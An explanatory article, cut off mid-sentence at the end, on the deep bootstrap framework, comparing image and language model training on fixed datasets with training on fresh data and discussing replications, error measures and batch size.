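# The deep bootstrap finding: how training on a fixed dataset tracks training on fresh data

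## What do offline training, online training and training time mean?

The deep bootstrap finding comes from *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020), which compared two ways of training image classifiers. The ordinary method goes over one fixed collection of labelled images many times, while the other uses new images at every step. After the same number of steps, the two networks had nearly the same test error, until the network trained on the fixed collection had learned it almost completely. After that, only the network trained on new images kept improving.

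By that point, one network may have trained on a hundred times as many different images as the other. In *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021) acknowledge that one might expect the two networks to be unrelated. Explaining what they compared, and why, requires a few terms.

### Steps, batches and epochs

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$ with a long list of adjustable numbers $w$, called its parameters. For an image classifier, the input $x$ is an image and the output is a probability for each possible label. A loss function compares one prediction with the correct label $y$. The loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Training means changing $w$ repeatedly to reduce the loss.

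The standard way to do this is stochastic gradient descent. In its simplest form, one step picks a training sample at random, computes the gradient of the loss on that sample (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and moves $w$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla_w \, \text{loss}(f(x_i; w_t), y_i)$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a small group of samples, called a batch, because the average is less noisy than a single gradient. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, "stochastic gradient descent" means using a batch size of one, and a mini-batch has about 10 to 1,000 samples. Researchers mostly use "stochastic gradient descent" for both cases. Nakkiran and colleagues used batches of 128.

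An epoch is one full pass over the training set. The usual practice is to shuffle the set and go through it in that order, using each sample once per epoch.

Training time, written $t$, is the number of steps taken, not the hours elapsed. A larger learning rate or batch changes what one step achieves, so comparing two runs at the same $t$ only makes sense if they share the same network design, learning rates and batch size.

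### Loss and error, on old samples and new ones

Given a training set of $n$ samples, the empirical loss is the average loss over those $n$ samples. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution that the samples came from:

$$L_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i; w), y_i), \qquad L(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(f(X; w), Y)\right]$$

People care about the population loss, but they can't compute it exactly because that would take every image the source could produce. Instead, they estimate it by measuring the loss on samples held out of training. Training error is the fraction of training samples that the network labels wrongly, and test error is the same fraction for held-out samples. A model's generalization gap is its test error minus its training error.

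Large networks can often interpolate, which means they fit every sample in the training set and bring training error to zero. Such a network can still perform well on new data, although the traditional textbook view predicts that a model flexible enough to interpolate will perform badly. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, give the example of a network with about 1.6 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of images in ten classes with 50,000 training examples. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the network correctly labels 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images. With the safeguards, test accuracy rises to about 89%, and training accuracy is still 100%.

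### Two runs that differ only in their data

An offline run is ordinary training, which reuses a fixed set of $n$ samples over many epochs. An online run uses the same code, network design, learning rates and batch size, but draws a fresh batch from the data distribution at every step and never repeats a sample. Nakkiran and colleagues call the offline run the "Real World" and the online run the "Ideal World".

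With 50,000 training samples and a batch size of 128, one epoch takes 391 steps (390 full batches and a last one of 80 samples), so 100 epochs take 39,100 steps. Over those steps, both the offline and online runs process 5 million samples, but the offline run uses the same 50,000 samples 100 times, while every sample in the online run is different.

| Training time | Samples processed, either run | Distinct samples, offline run | Distinct samples, online run |
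|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 391 steps (1 epoch) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 3,910 steps (10 epochs) | 500,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 39,100 steps (100 epochs) | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

The sample count is the number of distinct samples seen so far. It equals $t$ times the batch size in an online run, but in an offline run it stops growing after the first epoch while $t$ keeps increasing.

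The runs do not differ in kind for the first 391 steps, since neither has repeated a sample. From step 392 on, they reduce different losses. In an online run, the current parameters depend only on earlier samples, so the next batch is independent of them. The gradient averaged over all possible batches is therefore exactly the gradient of the population loss. This is why Hardt and Recht can say that a method that uses each sample only once minimizes the population loss. After the first epoch of an offline run, the parameters already depend on the samples in the next batch, so the steps follow, on average, the gradient of the empirical loss instead.

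In some problems, training on a fixed dataset brings no improvement after the first pass. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a random quantity $Y$ with variance $\sigma^2$, using the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - Y)^2$. Hardt and Recht show that with a step size of $1/k$ at step $k$, gradient descent computes the running average of the draws so far. After $k$ fresh draws, the expected population loss is $\sigma^2/2k$ above the best possible value, and no other estimator could do better with the same draws. Offline training instead cycles through a fixed set of $n$ draws. The running average equals the mean of those $n$ draws at the end of every pass, so the excess loss is still $\sigma^2/2n$ after a hundred passes. Online training for the same number of steps reduces it to $\sigma^2/200n$.

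Image classifiers keep improving for many passes over the same images. The deep bootstrap finding is that, for most of training, each step on old images reduces test error about as much as a step on new ones would.

### Two ways to split test error

The classical way to study test error is to write it as training error plus the generalization gap. With $f_t^{\text{off}}$ for the network after $t$ steps of an offline run:

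$$\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{off}}) = \text{Train}(f_t^{\text{off}}) + \left[\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{off}}) - \text{Train}(f_t^{\text{off}})\right]$$

This is true of any numbers. It is useful when it splits one hard problem into two easier ones, reducing training error by optimization and then proving that the generalization gap cannot be large.

Once a network interpolates, its training error is zero and its generalization gap equals its test error, so explaining one is the same task as explaining the other. The CIFAR-10 network above, for example, has a training error of 0 and a test error of 14.25%, so its gap is 14.25 points. Hardt and Recht also describe replacing all the training labels with random ones. Training still drives the loss on the training set to zero, but test error goes to 90%, which is what blind guessing gives with ten classes. So a network that has learned a good deal about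 images can have the same training error as one that has learned nothing transferable. Nakkiran and colleagues also object that most, if not all, known techniques for bounding the generalization gap remain vacuous for modern networks, meaning that the bounds are too loose to rule anything out.

Their alternative brings in the online run. With $f_t^{\text{on}}$ for the network after $t$ online steps:

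$$\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{off}}) = \text{Test}(f_t^{\text{on}}) + \left[\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{off}}) - \text{Test}(f_t^{\text{on}})\right]$$

The bracketed term is the bootstrap gap, which is how much worse the offline run does at the same step because it reuses data. The word "bootstrap" comes from statistics. Bradley Efron's 1979 bootstrap redraws from an existing sample as a stand-in for drawing from the population, and an offline run does something similar. Every quantity in this equation is a test quantity. Training error only determines when the comparison ends. Nakkiran and colleagues stop both runs at the saturation time, when the offline run's training error falls below 1%, because the offline network then has almost nothing left to fit.

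Suppose an offline run has a training error of 1% and a test error of 12%, and the online run has a test error of 10% at the same step. The classical split divides the 12% into the 1% training error and the 11-point gap between training and test error, and nobody knows how to bound that gap. The new split divides it into the online run's 10% and a 2-point gap between the two runs. Most of the test error then depends on how fast the network reduces its error when data never run out. Overfitting doesn't affect that speed, because an online run has no fixed training set to overfit. As Sedghi and Nakkiran note, an online run also has no difference between training error and test error.

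Like the old equation, the new one is a tautology, and it could fail in the same way. If the bootstrap gap were usually large, the puzzle would only have moved from one term to another. The split is therefore useful only if experiments show that the gap is small in practice. The size of the gap also depends on how one measures error. Nakkiran and colleagues state their main claim in terms of soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over test samples. The online term is hard to measure because few people who have 50,000 labelled images have another 5 million.

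### Stages, and what sets their timing

As a network trains, its test error falls and what it computes also changes. Learning that proceeds through distinct periods, each marked by such a change, is called stagewise development. Language models, which predict the next word of a text, are an example. Early in training, their predictions mostly reflect how common each word is, regardless of the words before it. Later they reflect which word tends to come after the previous one, and later still they reflect longer runs of words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, traced this progression through more than 1,400 saved snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The order was the same in every model they tested, and the main difference was in the timing.

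The timing of each phase could depend on the number of training steps or the number of distinct samples processed. A single online run cannot show which, because both increase together. Comparing runs with different batch sizes helps a little. Michaelov and colleagues observe that their models trained with about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step generally entered each phase in fewer steps than those trained with about two million. If the amount of data determined the timing, one would expect the smaller batches to take more steps. But the two groups also trained on different text, so this is weak evidence. An offline run separates the two quantities more cleanly, because the number of distinct samples stops growing after one epoch while training time continues to increase. Any new stage that appears after that required more steps but no additional data.

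Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that understanding how a model develops would let developers intervene during training, for instance by changing the data before a model has firmly memorized sensitive text. To do that, they need to know whether to count steps or samples.

Some researchers explain stages with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. In that theory, stages arise as the number of samples $n$ grows, but an ordinary training run keeps $n$ fixed and lets $t$ grow. Despite this difference, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) model the optimizer's path as an idealized Bayesian learning process and test the resulting predictions on real networks. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and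 colleagues (2024) treat the relation between the two as an analogy that guides their method, and write that the general connection "remains to be understood".

The analogy with Bayesian inference would be much stronger if training time and data were interchangeable, since taking more steps would then amount to having more samples. The deep bootstrap finding does not prove that they are. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the test error of two training runs, and a small bootstrap gap between them does not show whether either run behaves like Bayesian inference on a growing dataset.

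## What did the deep bootstrap experiments do and find?

To get enough labelled images for their online runs, Nakkiran and colleagues generated millions of artificial images with a neural network. They also chose a task with enough real photographs to approximate an endless supply.

### Where the fresh images came from

The artificial dataset, CIFAR-5m, has about 6 million small colour images that look like those in CIFAR-10. They come from a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then gradually turn pure noise into a new image. The generated images had no labels, so Nakkiran and colleagues labelled them with a second network, which classifies CIFAR-10 images with 98.5% accuracy. They used 5 million of the images for training and kept the rest for testing.

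Both runs in each comparison use artificial images from CIFAR-5m. The offline run trains repeatedly on 50,000 of them, while the online run uses each of 5 million images once. If the offline run had used the real CIFAR-10 images, a difference between the two networks could have come from the images rather than the repetition.

The second dataset, ImageNet-DogBird, consists of real photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs with fine categories, including many kinds of dog and bird. Nakkiran and colleagues merged these into two classes, which gave them 155,000 photographs and the simple task of telling dogs from birds. The offline run used 10,000 of the photographs for 120 epochs, so it processed 1.2 million images, counting repeats. To match that, the online run had to go over all 155,000 almost eight times. It therefore only approximates training on fresh data, because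 it also repeats images, though from a set about fifteen times as large.

### The protocol and the stopping rule

The two runs use the same code, settings and data augmentation. Augmentation alters each image at random, for instance by shifting or mirroring it, before the network processes it. An offline run alters the same image in a new way at every epoch, while an online run alters each image once. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the main comparison ten times and took the median.

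The comparison ends at the saturation time, the first step at which the offline run's training error is below 1%:

$$T(n) = \min\{\, t : \text{TrainError}(f_t^{\text{off}}) < 1\% \,\}$$

The time $T(n)$ depends on the network, the data and the training procedure as well as on $n$. The claim is that for realistic choices of these, the two runs have nearly the same test soft-error at every step up to $T(n)$.

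The claim would be false without the end point, because only the online run keeps improving after saturation. With enough further training, the gap between the two runs could grow to about as much as the online run still had left to improve.

The rule depends only on training error, so the curves could separate before training error reaches 1%, which would make the claim false. For example, a network could start memorizing individual images as soon as they repeat. Its training error would then fall to 1% within a few epochs while its test error barely moved. The online run gains nothing from memorizing, so it would be far ahead by that point. In the experiments, this mostly did not happen.

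In practice, people often train well past saturation. In slides on the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues connect their claim to ordinary practice in two steps. An offline run that goes on as long as possible ends with about the same test error as one that stops at $T(n)$, and that run in turn has about the same test error as an online run at $T(n)$. Together these give

$$\text{FinalError}(n) \approx \text{Test}(f_{T(n)}^{\text{on}})$$

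Either approximation could fail while the other holds. The first concerns what happens to a single offline run after it has fitted its data, and the second compares two runs.

### Different networks, the same match

The main comparison on CIFAR-5m uses three very different networks. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and it has shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them.

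For each network, the offline and online curves lay close together. The ResNet ended with a much lower test error than the MLP in both runs. At a given step, switching from an MLP to a ResNet made far more difference than replacing 50,000 repeated images with 5 million fresh ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a range of standard networks at three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), and the match held across them. This could be a selection effect, because researchers may have settled on the standard networks for doing well on small datasets. To test networks that nobody had selected, the team drew 500 at random from DARTS, a large space of convolutional designs used in automated architecture search. Each network's two runs often had soft-errors within 3% of each other, even though the random networks differed widely in how well they performed. This experiment shows a strong tendency,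 though there may be exceptions.

The match also held when the optimizer was switched from plain stochastic gradient descent to Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Practitioners have long known that test error tends to drop sharply when they cut the learning rate partway through training. In these experiments the error dropped after such cuts in the online run too, so reduced overfitting can't fully explain the drop.

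The comparison most relevant to older explanations of generalization is between D-CONV, a deep convolutional network, and D-FC, a fully connected network that can represent every function D-CONV can, and many others. Both reach zero training error on the same 50,000 images, but D-CONV has a much lower test error. Since D-FC could represent the same solution, the usual explanation is implicit bias, meaning that among the many functions that fit the training set, gradient descent on a convolutional network tends to find one that also works on new images. The online runs suggest that D-CONV's advantage can also be described as faster learning, because it reduces its error faster even when the data are always fresh and there is no choice to make among perfectly fitting functions.

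This only partly solves the puzzle. The question becomes why convolutional networks learn faster from images, and Nakkiran and colleagues list that kind of question among their open problems.

### What more data does

The sample-size experiment varies only $n$ across the offline runs and compares each run with the same online curve.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that an offline run with more samples takes more steps to saturate and also stays closer to the online curve before then. The delay is the larger effect. Suppose the online run has a test error of 20% after 4,000 steps and 12% after 16,000. An offline run on a small dataset that saturates at step 4,000 will end up near 20%, while a run on a larger dataset that saturates at step 16,000 will end up near 12%. At step 4,000, however, the two offline runs have almost the same test error. On this account, the larger dataset helps mostly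 because the network can keep learning from it for longer, and much less because it learns more from each step.

Counting repetitions helps explain why the gap narrows with more data. By step 3,910, a run on 50,000 images has made 10 passes over its training set, while a run on 5,000 images has made 100. The run on the larger set is therefore closer to training on fresh data, where no image repeats.

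If saturation time matters this much, one would like to know how it grows with $n$. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, provide a recent measurement on real CIFAR-10 images. They trained a convolutional network on subsets ranging from one sixteenth of the training set to all of it, and recorded how many epochs it took to reach 95% training accuracy. That is a looser threshold than 1% error, but it measures the same kind of thing. With fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of epochs followed

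$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

with $a$ about 10.3 and $b$ about 75,000. Multiplying by $n$ gives the total number of samples processed, $an + b$, which is proportional to the number of steps. For 3,125 images this comes to about 107,000 samples, and for 50,000 images to about 590,000. Sixteen times as many images therefore need about five and a half times as many steps. Small datasets need more epochs but fewer steps.

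The growth of $T(n)$ affects how quickly more data reduces test error. Nakkiran and colleagues note that online test error falls roughly as a power of the number of steps. If it falls as $t^{-\alpha}$ and saturation time grows as $n^{\beta}$, then the final offline error falls as

$$\text{FinalError}(n) \propto \left(n^{\beta}\right)^{-\alpha} = n^{-\alpha\beta}$$

When saturation time is proportional to $n$, $\beta$ is 1, and the error falls at the same rate with data as with online steps. Attri and Guth's formula gives an average $\beta$ of about 0.6 between 3,125 and 50,000 images, and $\beta$ approaches 1 for larger sets, where the constant $b$ has little effect. So assuming proportionality is reasonable for large datasets but too optimistic for small ones.

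### Augmentation and pretraining

Augmentation has the same main effect as more data. The altered copies are harder to fit than the originals, so the offline run takes longer to saturate and follows the online curve further down. Sedghi and Nakkiran report that this longer offline training is the main benefit. People often say that augmentation works by teaching the network what doesn't matter, for example that a mirrored cat is still a cat, but if this were most of the benefit, one would expect augmentation to help the online run as well. Some aggressive methods even slow the online run down, including mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and cutout, which blanks out part of an image. They make the network train on pictures unlike any it will have to classify, but they still help offline because the extra training time outweighs the harm.

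Pretraining means training a network on one dataset before training it on another. One experiment compared Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet with others that started from random parameters. The pretrained ones had lower test error offline, and they also reduced their error faster online, by nearly enough to account for the offline improvement. Pretraining is usually used when the second dataset is small, but here it helped nearly as much when that dataset was effectively infinite, so little of its benefit came from preventing overfitting. Augmentation, by contrast, matters mainly when data are limited.

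### Fast online learners as good generalizers

The paper's subtitle is "Good Online Learners are Good Offline Generalizers", and this is how Nakkiran and colleagues read their results. A network that learns quickly from fresh data will do well on new images after training on a fixed set. Speed online is not enough, though, because a network could also fit its training set so quickly that it has no time to benefit. Sedghi and Nakkiran therefore give two conditions for a good design: test error should fall fast in the online run, and training error should fall slowly in the offline run. They credit convolutions, shortcuts between layers and pretraining mainly with the first, and regularization and augmentation mainly with the second. (Regularization covers methods that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely.)

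This reading would explain why engineers with very large datasets and engineers with small ones largely end up with the same architectures, which otherwise has no obvious explanation. Those who train on billions of examples want networks that learn fast, while those with 50,000 examples want networks that generalize. If final test error on a small dataset is just the online error at saturation time, these are nearly the same property.

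Random labels show how the new account differs from the old one. A network that fits them perfectly has a generalization gap of 90 points but a bootstrap gap of zero, because a network trained online on random labels also has nothing to learn and has 90% test error.

The framework is impractical for predicting the final error on 50,000 images because the prediction requires the online curve, and anyone with enough data to measure that curve would train on all of it. Its value is in explanation. It identifies what a theory of generalization would have to predict, which is how fast a model learns on the population loss and how long it takes to fit a finite sample. The paper's abstract puts "because" in quotation marks when it says that convolutional networks generalize better because they learn faster online. The experiments show that the two properties occur together across many designs, but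 they don't show that one causes the other.

Nakkiran and colleagues also report that the match can fail under double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. Near the peak, the offline run does badly but the online run does not. They warn that the match may also fail wherever soft-error does not fall steadily, and they do not rule out failures with unusual data, networks or optimizers. The match fails for standard linear regression. It also depends on the measure used, since offline test loss can climb while soft-error stays level. They do not formally define "realistic" in their main claim, so a failure on some odd problem would not refute it.

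### How much do the substitutes for fresh data matter?

The diffusion model that generated the 5 million fresh images in CIFAR-5m learned from 50,000 real images. If it produced only slight variations on its training images, the online run would effectively be training on repeated data too, and the two runs would match for that trivial reason.

The results are evidence against the extreme version of this worry. A network that has fitted 50,000 samples of CIFAR-5m still has a test error well above its training error, and the online run keeps improving long after its first 50,000 images. If most held-out images were near copies of the training images, the network would classify most of them correctly too. The comparison between the two runs is also fair regardless of how CIFAR-5m relates to real photographs, because both runs sample the same distribution.

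The evidence is mixed on whether the result carries over to real images. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a WideResNet on 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m, and it classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Networks of this type usually reach 96% or more after training on real images, so the synthetic images are good but not equivalent to real ones. *ModHiFi* (2025) reports a Fréchet inception distance of 15.95 between CIFAR-5m and the CIFAR-10 training set. This measure compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images, and is zero when the statistics of those features are identical. A comparable synthetic version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is closer to its original, with a distance of 4.74.

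A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier learns differently. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) tested a different diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and concluded that its images have almost the same properties as real ones as input to a classifier, even though they differ on measures like this one. Overall, though, the paper found that synthetic images make somewhat worse training data.

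CIFAR-5m's labels may be a bigger problem than its images. A classifier assigned every label, so each image has exactly one label, and some neural network can reproduce all of them. Real datasets contain ambiguous images and mislabeled ones. An offline run that reaches 1% training error has to memorize the wrong labels, while an online run uses each mislabeled image only once and can average the mistakes out. CIFAR-5m therefore leaves out one of the most likely reasons for the two runs to differ.

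ImageNet-DogBird avoids the problem of artificial pictures but has no truly fresh data. On this dataset, 120 passes over 10,000 photographs do about as well as 8 passes over 155,000. Extending this result to fresh data requires assuming that 8 passes do almost as well as one pass over eight times as many photographs, which is plausible. For language models, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, but finds that the number of passes possible without much loss depends on the size and distribution of the data. The two datasets have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat unlikely that both would produce the same false match, but neither tests the claim on real data that are also completely fresh.

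### Replications and extensions

Such data is easiest to find in text. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-small, an early language model, both online and offline on C4, a large collection of web text. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m and a newer convolutional network on ImageNet, where they approximated online training with 10 augmented epochs. The offline curves at first tracked the online ones, as the deep bootstrap predicts, and then levelled off.

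The study focused mainly on batch size. Small batches make each step noisier. Online, the large-batch runs were consistently ahead at the same number of steps. Offline, they also led at first, but they got stuck at a higher loss and the small-batch runs eventually overtook them. So the settings that give the best online curve can give a worse final result offline. This fits the two-part account if large batches also make the network saturate sooner, but it means the 2020 paper's subtitle shouldn't be taken too literally. The study partly replicates the 2020 finding, since its vision experiments reuse CIFAR-5m, and it extends the early match between online and offline training to real text.

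Fonseca and Guidetti (2022), in *Similarity and Generalization*, studied the task of judging whether two images belong to the same class, instead of classification. They used the 240,000 training images of digits from EMNIST, a set of real handwritten characters. The offline run made 40 passes over 12,000 pairs of images, and the online run made one pass over 480,000 pairs. The online pairs were not entirely fresh, because each image appeared in about four of them.

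They then gave 10% of the pairs the wrong label. Both runs did worse, the offline run more so, and the two no longer matched in any setup they tried. The offline MLP diverged from its online counterpart earlier than the offline convolutional network did. One would expect this failure given that CIFAR-5m has clean labels, and it suggests that the 2020 results describe well-labelled data better than data in general. The study is small, with four or five trials per curve, and the differences between similarity judgements and classification could also have affected the results.

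More recently, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) used a much larger dataset to train networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. The full training set has 34 million samples, and in the main experiments the networks saw each one once. When networks instead trained on only 1% of the data for tens of epochs, error followed the same scaling laws as in single-pass training. Equivariant networks, in which rotating the molecule automatically rotates the predicted forces, did this without data augmentation, but other networks overfitted unless they also trained on augmented data. As in the image experiments, augmentation made it possible to reuse a small dataset for longer. The result extends the pattern beyond classification to a problem with continuous outputs.

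The least clear-cut evidence comes from Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*. In self-distillation, a network learns from unlabelled images by matching the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself on different views of the same image. The researchers used seven image collections and, for each one, compared training on small random subsets with training on the full collection for the same number of steps. They then froze each network and measured how well its features worked for classifying images from other datasets.

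On Maxar, a collection of 51 million satellite images, repeating a small subset worked better than training on fresh data. After 200 million image presentations, a network that had repeated 1.5% of the collection about 270 times scored 92.24%, while one that had seen the whole collection about four times scored 89.12%. The network trained on the subset was already ahead at 50 million presentations, before the other had repeated any images, so an offline run had beaten a true online run at the same step.

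The results on ImageNet were the opposite. A network trained on about half of its 1.28 million images was 0.93 points ahead after 20 million presentations and 4.65 points behind after 100 million. On Waymo, a collection of driving scenes, the size of the subset made little difference. Barseghyan and colleagues chose the satellite and driving collections partly because they contain many near-duplicates. With so much redundancy, a new image may add little information. That could explain why fresh images don't help, but not why they would do worse than repeated ones.

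These results don't directly contradict the 2020 claim. Self-distillation has no labels and so no training error in the original sense, which leaves no saturation time at which to stop the comparison. The ImageNet reversal might be an offline run levelling off after it has exhausted its data, as the deep bootstrap predicts. The Maxar result is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the offline run does better. At least for self-distillation, online and offline runs with the same number of steps can give different results, and which does better can depend on the images.

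## What is equated: steps or samples, and by which measure?

Nakkiran and colleagues compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh data by measuring soft-error after equal numbers of steps. The same two runs can look much less alike under a different measure or a different way of counting progress.

### Soft-error, error and loss

Nakkiran and colleagues plotted three measures for the same pair of ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-5m. The soft-error curves stayed close together, the hard-error curves were somewhat further apart, and the test losses diverged drastically. Hard error is ordinary test error, which counts only whether the top-ranked label is right.

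The losses diverge because the offline network becomes overconfident. Once it labels almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme, so its weights keep growing. It then assigns very high probabilities to its answers on test images too, including the wrong ones. The online network's probabilities stay more spread out because it keeps training on new images, some of which it gets wrong, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

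The loss on one sample is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If $p$ falls from 1% to 0.01% on an image that the network gets wrong, the soft-error barely changes, from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average loss.

The gap in hard error was often reasonably small too, but less consistently. Networks trained with a squared loss, which do not output probabilities, also roughly matched in hard error, though some of the most accurate ones deviated.

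### An example with noisy labels

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer soft-error. Suppose that for a certain kind of image the correct label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and nothing in the image reveals which. An ideal online network learns to output 0.8 for label 1. Its top-ranked label is always 1, so its hard error is 0.20, the lowest possible. Its soft-error is higher, because it gives probability 0.2 to the correct label whenever that label is 0:

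$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

An offline network that interpolates fits every training label, including the 20% that are 0. Suppose it behaves like a sampler on new images, predicting 1 for 80% of them and 0 for the rest, and assigns nearly all the probability to its predicted label each time. Its prediction and the correct label are then like two independent draws, which differ with probability 0.32. Because nearly all the probability is on the predicted label, its soft-error is also about 0.32.

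| Measure | Ideal online network | Offline sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Hard error | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Soft-error | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loss, if the sampler is 99% confident | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| Loss, if the sampler is 99.99% confident | 0.50 | 2.95 |

If the more common label has probability $q$, the difference in hard error is $(1-q)(2q-1)$ and the difference in soft error is zero. With clean labels, $q$ is 1 and the difference in hard error is also zero. CIFAR-5m has clean labels in this sense, so the main experiments did not test the case where the choice of measure matters most.

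### Do interpolating networks behave like samplers?

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled each CIFAR-10 image only as an animal or an object, and changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". They trained a convolutional network on these labels to zero training error. On test images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, even though the labels never identified which animals were cats. An ideal classifier would have called every cat an animal, because 70% of cats had that label.

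In another experiment they mislabelled a varying share of one class as another, from none to all of it. The share of test images that the network misclassified in this way rose roughly in proportion to the noise, whereas an ideal classifier would switch abruptly once more than half the labels were wrong.

They call this pattern distributional generalization, meaning that a network's outputs on test images and training images have similar distributions, not only similar average error. An interpolating network outputs the training labels on the training set, including any label noise. The formal conjecture covers groups of images that the same kind of network could learn to distinguish using the same number of samples. It predicts that, within each group, the network's test outputs occur in about the same proportions as the labels. An MLP, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, did not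 reproduce the cat result.

Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture, under mild assumptions, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. The conjecture fails for ensembles, which take a vote among several networks and so come closer to the ideal classifier.

The sampling behaviour also takes time to appear. In an experiment with noisy labels, the network did not fit the noise at first, and its test answers did not reproduce it. As training continued, it began to do both together. With noisy labels, the hard errors of the offline and online runs should therefore separate gradually as the offline run approaches saturation.

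### Does soft-error weaken the claim?

Nakkiran and colleagues wanted a bootstrap gap that shrinks to zero as networks and datasets grow together. If the networks always interpolate and some labels are unpredictable, the gap in hard error stays above zero. In the example above, it is 12 percentage points with any amount of data. The gap in soft error can shrink to zero, which makes the general claim well posed.

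Using soft-error also makes the claim weaker. In the example, the online network's top-ranked label is right 80% of the time and the other network's is right 68% of the time, yet their soft-errors are equal because the measure penalizes the online network for being correctly uncertain. If the online network gave its top-ranked label a probability of 1 instead of 0.8, its soft-error would fall to 0.20, although it had learned nothing more.

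The choice of measure matters little with clean labels, since the two runs also stay reasonably close in hard error. With noisy labels, they can have similar soft-error but very different accuracy. The choice also matters for theories stated in terms of loss, including singular learning theory, because the two runs differ most in loss.

### Why a fixed batch size hides the difference between steps and samples

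The main comparisons all used batches of 128, so the number of steps and the number of samples processed, counting repeats, always rose together. The experiments therefore can't show whether progress depends on steps or on samples.

Changing the batch size can distinguish the effect of steps from the effect of samples. Suppose one online run uses batches of 128 and another uses batches of 512. If only steps matter, the runs should have the same loss after the same number of steps. If only samples matter, the run with batches of 512 should reach each loss in a quarter as many steps.

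Vyas and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed in their batch-size experiments. In online training, larger batches did better at equal numbers of steps, but on CIFAR-5m they did worse at equal numbers of samples. Larger batches improved the progress made per step, but not in proportion to the extra samples.

They explain this with the "golden path", their name for the route that training would take if every step used the exact gradient of the population loss. On this account, small-batch runs follow roughly the same route with more noise. The alternative is a "fork in the road", where noise sends the network towards a different solution.

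For a simple quadratic loss, $\frac{1}{2}w^\top H w$, they prove that batch noise does not change the average route. If each gradient has random noise $\xi_t$ with mean zero, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta(Hw_t + \xi_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}[w_t] = (I - \eta H)^t w_0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The average position after $t$ steps does not depend on the batch size. A smaller batch only scatters the runs more widely around it, which raises their average loss.

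The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, so Vyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the batch size partway through training. In the text experiment, they switched GPT-2-small from batches of 64 sequences to batches of 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a network that had used the larger batches from the start, but shifted to the right. The shift means the small-batch run had made less progress per step. In the corresponding image experiment, the curves lined up without a shift. Steps alone therefore describe progress better in the image experiment than in the text one.

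They also compared the networks' predictions. One ResNet-18 trained on batches of 32 for 1,500 steps and then switched to batches of 512. By the switch it had processed 48,000 images, compared with 768,000 for a network that used batches of 512 throughout. Soon after the switch, its predicted probabilities differed from those of a large-batch network with the same loss about as much as two independently trained large-batch networks differed from each other. A similar test on text gave the same result. In these tests, batch noise slowed training but did not noticeably change the functions the networks learned.

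If batch noise matters this little, the number of steps largely determines progress over a range of batch sizes. The phrase "time tracks sample count" is then misleading. After the same number of steps, a run with batches of 512 has used sixteen times as many fresh samples as a run with batches of 32, but may have made about the same progress.

### Critical batch size

Research on how large a batch can usefully be seems to contradict this. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated how much one step can reduce the loss when the learning rate is as good as possible for each batch size $B$. With a small batch, the gradient is noisy and only a small step is safe. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and allows a larger step. The best expected improvement is

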